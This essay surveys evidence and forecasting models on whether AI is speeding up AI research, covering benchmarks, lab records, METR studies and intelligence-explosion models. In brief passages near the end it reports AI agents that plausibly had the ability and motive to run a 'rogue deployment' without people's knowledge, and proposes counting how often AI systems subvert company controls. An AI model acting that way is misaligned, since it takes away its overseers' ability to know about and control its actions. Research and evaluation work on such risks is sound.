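Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel gives AI's progress in fields with checkable answers as one reason. The speed of the change in mathematics makes this a serious argument. In July 2025, AI winning a gold medal in a contest for high-school students was headline news, and 16 months later AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had extrapolated from AI's record on open problems in 2025 would have badly underestimated its progress.

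Patel doesn't think success in mathematics carries over to everything. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) rejects the idea that a model like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Patel has long argued that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. The forecast therefore depends on AI research being more like mathematics than like most office jobs.

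Kapoor and Narayanan, who conceived the shadow evaluations, doubt that AI's success on tasks with verifiable answers predicts success on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But if the gap is growing, each new theorem is weaker evidence about when AI will be able to run a research project.

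The direct evidence on transfer is thin. Some of it comes from models that have records in both fields:

| Model | In mathematics | In AI research and related work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved a longstanding problem by July 2026 | Achieved 15% of a human training method's gain; made no new contribution in a whole research project |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved 3% of the selected Erdős problems | Needed less compute than the best experts in *TasteVal* |
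| GPT-6.2 Astra | Supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm | Fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee |

The first and last rows support Kapoor and colleagues, since both models had done original mathematics and still struggled with less clearly defined work. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because a model needs only one success to become known for solving an open problem, whereas a test of research work counts every failure. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% on a fixed set of problems looks far less impressive than a list of solved problems.

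GPT-6 Astra led on Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks, but in *TasteVal* it scored slightly below Claude Fable 5.1 and well below Opus 5.5. This suggests that its advantage in mathematics did not give it the best experimental judgment, though the margins of error in *TasteVal* are wide enough that the true order could be different.

Two findings give Patel's view some support. Models that do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do well on others, and *TasteVal*'s compute multiplier began to rise faster a few months before the wave of mathematical results. One general improvement could explain both the faster rise and the mathematical results. But *TasteVal* gives its agents a score for checking their work, much as Lean checks a proof, and models did worse without one. These findings are therefore better evidence of transfer to the parts of AI research with a clear measure of success, such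 as making training faster, than to the rest.

Most of the mathematical results also came from models that OpenAI and Anthropic had not released, while outside researchers had to test research ability on public ones. Some of the apparent gap between the fields may therefore reflect differences between the models. A fairer test would give the model behind the October results a set of AI research projects, some with a score to check and some without, and count every attempt.

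## Records from inside AI laboratories: measuring research speed directly

AI companies use their newest models on real research, including models that outsiders can't test, so their records come closest to measuring how much AI speeds up research, which is what forecasters want benchmarks to predict. A model could do well on every test in the previous sections and still not speed up research much, perhaps because compute is short or because people have to check everything it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that evidence from inside the companies is needed.

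That evidence is hard to interpret. The companies choose what to publish. People also change what they work on once agents make some tasks easier, so their work before and after is hard to compare. It is also much easier to count lines of code or hours of agent time than to measure research progress.

### What OpenAI's agents do all day

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports coding-agent use across the company's whole research organization. The median researcher used agents only modestly in January. By mid-August, the median was more than $600 worth of agent output a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. Willison read a jump in the median from about $150 in July off OpenAI's chart, and guessed that staff had just gained access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the jump could reflect a higher price per token rather than more work.

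In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that people worked. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. But running time is a weak measure of useful work. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach counts as much as one that succeeds, and if a researcher gives four agents the same task and keeps the best answer, all four count. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown a lot too.

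Total activity can stay almost the same while the research changes. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by about 2%.

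OpenAI's data on success are more relevant to research judgment. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 80% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% without intervention. METR's time horizons come from tasks that agents do alone, so the two success rates aren't comparable.

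OpenAI counts interventions the same way whether they correct a file name or replace the agent's whole plan. Counting these separately would be one of the best ways to find out how much judgment people still supply.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. That small share is only weak evidence that agents make few planning decisions. A program can take thousands of tokens to write, but choosing between two projects may take one sentence, so planning would be a small share even if agents made all the decisions. More informatively, OpenAI states directly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

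OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern in this sense doesn't need to choose problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training of Luna, described earlier, seems to be this kind of work. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would presumably require much more judgment.

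### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this implies for researchers' total output. Coding is only part of their job, so their output need not have risen eightfold. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

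A simple formula, which is only an illustration, shows what the answer depends on. Let *K* be the amount of code and *E* everything else that research needs, including judgment:

$$\text{output} = K^{a}\,E^{1-a}.$$

If *K* grows eightfold and *E* stays the same, output grows by a factor of $8^a$. When code and everything else matter equally, *a* is 0.5 and output rises 2.8-fold; if *a* is 0.25, it rises only 1.7-fold. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output doubles when *a* is 0.5. A count of merged code can't show what *a* is or whether *E* has changed.

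It is also hard to tell how much human work a piece of code represents. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate the hours of human work in code changes made by engineers on OpenAI's Codex. The models ranked the changes almost identically, but for the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Estimates like these may be good enough to show a trend, but not that somebody now does four times as much work as before.

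### Trials with and without AI

A randomized trial can measure the effect of AI more directly, because chance decides which tasks people may use it for. In a trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools, although they thought AI was making them faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, had a time horizon of about an hour, so it should have been able to do a fair amount of programming. When METR had an agent attempt a small set of the trial's tasks, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. A benchmark based on those tests would therefore have greatly overestimated the agent's usefulness.

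The 19% slowdown is now out of date because the tools have improved enormously. METR tried to repeat the measurement, but by February 2026 developers' reluctance to work without AI had become a problem (METR 2026). A growing share said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks that probably benefit most from AI.

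Suppose AI makes half of all tasks four times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. If every task takes an hour without AI, the average falls to 0.625 hours, a speedup of 1.6. If developers keep half of the tasks that AI helps with out of the trial, the measured speedup will be only 1.33. This bias will probably grow as people depend more on AI.

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they rely on people's impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), participants estimated a median 3-fold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. A gap is plausible, because people may use the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before. Looking back, participants estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025. In METR's trial, AI tools from around that time slowed developers down. The two groups did different work, so both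 results could be right, but participants' memories may not be reliable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

Anthropic has used a staff survey in its safety case. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

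### A faster pace at Anthropic

All of these numbers are about people's work. In its most ambitious study, METR examined whether the models themselves were improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

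The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose after that. The first row, from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is an earlier Anthropic estimate that didn't include the newest internal models.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
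|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | about 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with newer internal models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's range under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The lower estimate for all developers could mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

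METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the 80% estimate is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

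Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

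Anthropic's choice of what to publish also affected how fast its progress appeared. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. The difference matters because a doubling of progress due to AI is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the early-warning threshold then in force.

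A deeper limitation of using this study to check benchmarks is that AECI is itself made of benchmarks. METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. The study is good evidence that Anthropic's research is producing higher scores faster, but much weaker evidence that the models are improving faster at open-ended work. It also doesn't show who chose the experiments.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

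In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers' work must have sped up far more than twofold. Progress also depends on training compute, so if AI doubled the overall pace by improving software, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn requires both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

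$$\text{algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experimental compute}},$$

and labor has to speed up four- to ninefold to produce that result. Improvements also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally reported, though such reports have the same weaknesses as METR's surveys.

Others convert labor speed into progress very differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that progress would double if labor became about five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's statements implied that labor would have to become about forty times as fast. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that some of these measures ignore how AI changes which work a company does.

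Cotra's formula also shows why we can't tell from a faster pace of progress whether agents have good research judgment. Better choices of experiments act like extra compute. Suppose the pace of algorithmic progress has tripled, which requires the product of labor and effective compute to be nine times as large. Researchers could be working nine times as fast and choosing experiments as well as before, or working 4.5 times as fast and choosing twice as well. Both would produce the same curve on AECI.

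### Why did OpenAI's pretraining loss fall so fast?

The second record of overall progress doesn't depend on benchmark tasks. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting unseen text before any post-training. If the model gives the correct *i*-th token a probability $p_i$, its loss over *N* tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year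 afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. By the formula, the typical probability of the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

The sevenfold figure is large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. If the loss had been falling by 0.04 a year before 2026, the same recent decline would be only a fourfold acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's full range as four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then.

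AI may have caused the drop by making OpenAI's pretraining research much more productive, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used compute it hadn't been able to use well before. This fits both the flat stretch and the timing of the drop, so METR would need further evidence to attribute the drop to AI.

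Better training data could also explain the drop in OpenAI's loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, they measured efficiency with benchmarks instead of loss, and at a tiny fraction of OpenAI's scale. Even if better data does explain the drop, agents may have helped to prepare that data.

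Some of the change could be measurement error. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how GPT-4o and later models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this could have hidden some progress before 2026. But a change made in 2024 can't by itself explain a sharp drop two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

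If AI research continues to speed up, the loss should keep falling quickly, but the gains from a two-year backlog should run out. Models released in 2027 will therefore be better evidence than the few released since February. Even a lasting acceleration wouldn't show whether agents had chosen the successful ideas or only helped people test them faster.

Pretraining loss also misses a lot of what makes models useful for research. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, doesn't affect this loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

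*TasteVal* provides a more relevant comparison for research judgment. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, so experimental judgment can improve a great deal with little change in loss. Loss may also fall a great deal with little improvement in judgment. Techkoll reports that two capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, show no break in trend to match the drop in loss. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long reasoning, so a model that predicts text better may not be better at solving problems to the same degree.

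### What would show that agents are making the decisions?

Researchers have proposed that companies track several other signs of automation. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. That share would rise if agents replaced researchers, but also if a company bought more chips. Another is the number of times AI systems subvert the company's controls, which is a better measure of safety than of who makes research decisions.

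A record of how researchers spend their time would be more revealing. If they spent far fewer hours planning experiments and interpreting results while the number of projects grew, agents would probably be doing more of that work. But researchers might be approving plans without reading them, so the company would also need to record how often researchers changed an agent's plan and whether the changes helped.

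Outside evaluators could collect some of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they use the models. The assessment focused on catastrophic risks and found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. With similar access, METR could ask who proposed each project and who decided to fund it.

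Counting the agents' proposals would still not show whether they were good. To find out, a company could have people and agents each propose experiments toward the same goal, choose at random which ones to run, and compare the improvement per GPU-hour. The same agents could write the code for both groups, as in *TasteVal*. Testing problem selection this way would take longer, because the company might not know for months whether a project had been worth starting.

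## How the gaps in measurement affect intelligence-explosion forecasts

Outsiders can't yet tell how good agents' research decisions are, but anyone who forecasts an intelligence explosion has to assume something about them. Some forecasters choose a value by intuition, and others infer one from the pace of AI progress. A forecaster can also leave research judgment out of the model, assuming it will improve along with everything else.

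### Where horizons and judgment enter the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, divides the automation of AI research into three stages:

| Stage | Milestone at the end | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Automated coder, able to replace a company's whole coding staff | METR's time horizon |
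| Automating research judgment | Superhuman AI researcher, with judgment equal to the best human researcher's | How good AI's judgment is by then and how fast it improves |
| Intelligence explosion | Superintelligence, twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional | Whether judgment improves faster than ideas get harder to find |

To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the group extrapolates METR's time horizons and guesses how long a horizon such a system would need. It then adjusts for slower growth in compute, for AI speeding up its own development, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the last. The group expects doublings to speed up eventually, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

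The forecast depends heavily on when that bend occurs. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that the setting that controls this timing could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the date would move by only one doubling time, or three to seven months at the rates METR has measured. More precise measurements of today's models would therefore do little to narrow the range.

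By August 2026 the group had come to see "huge weaknesses" in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends on the starting value:

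| Uplift in August 2026 | 1.04 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 8.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Date of the automated coder | Spring 2030 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's trial, as roughly a lower bound, and the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff is 4. The gap between these figures moves the date by less than three years, a big improvement on two decades. But the doubling time is also uncertain, and it too depends largely on staff's self-reports.

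Neither horizons nor coding uplift measures research judgment, which the model represents with separate parameters. One is how fast AI's judgment improves. Another is how much more the best human researcher gets out of the same experiments than the median researcher. Lifland raised this ratio from 3.7 to 4 in August, after seeing early results from *TasteVal*.

Research judgment matters most once AI does all the coding, because the company will then be short of compute for experiments and better coding will help less and less. In the model's fastest scenarios, improvements in judgment alone make each doubling of AI capability come sooner than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Even if METR's trend correctly predicted the month when the automated coder arrives, it would not indicate whether a taste-only singularity will follow.

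### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Forecasters need a separate estimate for judgment because automating most of a job can leave it nearly as slow as before. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project is about nine times as fast. If AI can do only 50 days' worth, the project takes 50.5 days and is only about twice as fast. The general formula is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor of $s$, then

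$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

Raising the share of research tasks that are automated from 90% to 99% speeds up research far more than raising it from 50% to 90%. Forecasts of very fast progress therefore depend on the last tasks to be automated. If those tasks involve research judgment, they are also the ones that benchmarks cover worst.

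The law underestimates the speedup if a company can work around the slow part, for example by running more experiments when it doesn't know which to choose. It also counts only the time judgment takes, so an AI that chose experiments as slowly as people do, but twice as well, would appear to save no time, even though the company would need half as many experiments.

According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is good evidence about the present, but a bottleneck can be hard to see at this stage. If AI could speed up 90% of the work, making that part 2.25 times as fast would double the overall pace, and nothing would yet suggest that the other 10% limited the overall speedup to tenfold.

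### Kwa's model without research judgment

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was too complicated and too sensitive to time horizon. In February 2026, Kwa proposed a model with eight parameters that doesn't use horizons at all. Its two equations are

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln CS - \ln E)\big).$$

Here $S$ is how efficiently software uses compute, $S'$ is how fast that efficiency rises, $L$ is the number of human researchers and $C$ is compute. The share of research tasks that AI has automated is $f$, which reaches 50% when effective compute, $CS$, equals $E$. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ give the returns to labor and compute, and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the ones that remain, so when $f$ is 75%, each remaining task has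 four times as many people as before.

The parameter $v$ is how quickly greater capability turns into automation. At the fast end of Kwa's range for $v$, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, compared with a 240-millionfold increase at the slow end. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, roughly the rate Kwa assumes for early 2026, that would take 2.7 years at the fast end and 7.5 years at the slow end. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Automation never reaches 100% in the model, but METR's note still gives a 300- to 3,000-fold increase in research output by 2035. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact dates.

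Kwa treats early research judgment as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and leaves out more advanced judgment. This could make the forecast wrong in either direction. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\zeta$ is 0.7, both within Kwa's ranges, an AI that chose experiments twice as well would make software progress 1.6 times as fast, because better choices act like extra compute. Achieving the same speedup through labor alone would require 11 times as much labor. Leaving out improvements like this makes the forecast dates too late.

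On the other hand, the model uses one curve for all research tasks, and this implies that the automation of judgment follows the same path as that of coding. If agents remained poor at choosing problems, $f$ could stall well below 99%. Kwa based the parameters on other forecasting models and on asking around, not on any test of judgment.

### Putting TasteVal into the AI Futures Model

*TasteVal* gave forecasters a measured rate of improvement to use instead. Jaffe and Sherburn took Kokotajlo's August settings, in which research judgment doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and replaced that rate with their own. They then ran 10,000 simulations:

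| | Kokotajlo's settings | With *TasteVal*'s rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of judgment | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The extrapolations assume that the rate since December 2025 will continue, and that it applies to research at leading companies as well as to eight tasks on a single chip. The measured rate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, so the data are compatible with the value Kokotajlo was already using. Part of the recent acceleration in the compute multiplier probably comes from the shape of the experts' progress curves.

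The most questionable assumption is that the parts of research judgment that *TasteVal* doesn't measure, such as problem selection, improve as fast as the parts it does measure. To see how much depends on this assumption, suppose that problem selection and experimental judgment contribute equally to research judgment, so that its growth rate is the average of theirs. Experimental judgment doubles every 4.6 points.

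| ECI points for problem selection to double | 4.6 | 9.2 | 31 | Never doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points for overall judgment to double | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.2 |

On this assumption, problem selection could improve almost seven times more slowly than experimental judgment before the overall rate fell to Kokotajlo's original rate of one doubling every 8 points. *TasteVal* would then be a reason to expect superintelligence sooner, though by less than the headline figures suggest. If problem selection counts for two-thirds of the total, it would have to double about every 13 points for the overall rate to be the same.

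However, averaging may be the wrong way to combine problem selection and experimental judgment. A company that keeps choosing worthless problems gains nothing from solving them efficiently, so the weaker ability alone could determine how fast research progresses. In that case, a rate measured only on experimental judgment would be of little use for forecasting takeoff.

Nobody has measured a trend in problem selection. *TASTE* is too imprecise to show one, and Hall and Myers and *IdeaTaste* disagree about whether agents are worse at choosing questions than at designing studies. Anthropic has compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is progress on judgment, but the comparison doesn't separate decisions within a project from the choice of project.

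### When would AI progress sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They describe a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort, which produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

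$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1.$$

The first term, $r$, is the return to research, measured as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year, so they set $r$ to 1. The second, $e$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The last is the number of ECI points gained by doubling algorithmic efficiency. It is about 4.5, based on the relationship between training compute and ECI scores and assuming that better algorithms help as much as extra compute.

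The threshold for $e$ is therefore 1/6.5, or 0.154. At that value, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency are just enough to double research effort. Since $r$ is 1, doubling research effort is just enough to keep progress at the same proportional rate as improvements get harder to find, and if $e$ is higher, progress accelerates.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no uplift at the start and a fourfold uplift by 2026, the figure Anthropic's staff reported. That gives 0.09 per point, which is well below the threshold even though they think the fourfold figure is too high. At that value, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%, and the loop fades. But 0.09 is an average over more than a year, and they expect the value to be rising.

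A randomized pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), offers a better kind of evidence. Participants spent eight hours trying to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. This would imply more than 0.154 per ECI point only if Fable 5 were less than four points above Opus 4.6. Even then, the speedup applies to people's time on a fixed-score task, and people's time is only part of research effort.

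The threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range up to tenfold a year, and research effort may now be growing much faster than before. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Changing either growth rate moves the threshold a lot:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Threshold per ECI point |
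|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 0.154 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 0.073 |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.32 |

With the second set of numbers, the estimate of 0.09 would already be above the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable but fragile.

### What TasteVal adds to the loop

In this model, better AI helps only by getting more research work out of each unit of compute that runs the models. *TasteVal* suggests a second benefit, which is that better choices get more out of the compute for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated its size from the doubling every 4.6 points:

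$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.6} = 0.151 \text{ per ECI point}.$$

This is remarkably close to 0.154, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The 0.151 counts only for the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. If $K$ is the share spent on running AI researchers, $X$ is the share spent on AI-directed experiments, and $\gamma$ is how much each ECI point improves the AI researchers, then the condition becomes

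$$\gamma K + 0.151\,X > 0.154.$$

Cunningham and colleagues put $\gamma$ between 0.15 and 0.3. The minimum value needed depends on how a company spends its money:

| Spent on people | Spent on experiments | Spent on running AI researchers | Minimum $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 33% | 20% | 47% | 0.27 |
| 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.35 |

A fully automated company would meet the condition over most of the plausible range. A company that still spent a third of its budget on people could meet it only with a high $\gamma$, and couldn't meet it at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. One estimate from 2024 put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, and most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments. So *TasteVal* shows that if AI could take over all the research, its improving judgment might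 be enough to keep progress accelerating, but not that an explosion has begun.

The calculation also assumes that judgment improves as fast in real research as on eight tasks with clear scores. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks that are easy to check but much more slowly at others. Such an acceleration could also be brief. If training a model requires two processes that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total compute falls by only almost half, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process. A growth spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion to forecasters who rely only on benchmarks.

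### The missing experiment on compute and labor

All of these models need to know how well extra research labor can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists describe this with a number $\rho$. In a simple version, with labor $L$ and experimental compute $X$ equally important,

$$\text{research output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is close to zero, each can partly replace the other. The more negative it is, the more output depends on whichever is scarcer. The AI Futures Model's median estimate is −0.15, according to Kwa, who uses zero. The difference sounds trivial, but it matters when AI makes labor abundant:

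| Increase in research output | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = -0.15$ | $\rho = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labor | 10-fold | 6.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 100 times the labor and twice the effective compute | 14-fold | 11-fold | 3.9-fold |

The second row shows how much research output would increase if an AI chose experiments twice as well. At −1, where compute is a severe bottleneck, better judgment nearly doubles output, compared with a 41% increase at zero. If compute is scarce, forecasts should therefore depend less on how many AI researchers a company can run and more on how good their judgment is.

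Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the value from past changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but their findings were inconclusive. In a 2025 piece for Epoch AI, Whitfill and Anson Ho therefore argued that settling the debate requires experiments. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues call this expensive and suggest varying the amount of AI labor instead. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

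This kind of experiment could also test judgment if some teams had an agent choose their experiments and others had people choose them. It would need compute on a realistic scale, because a shortage that hardly matters for small models may be severe for large ones.

### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a great deal in 19 months:

| Published | Milestone | Central date |
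|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, slightly stronger than an automated coder | 2027–2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all authors) |

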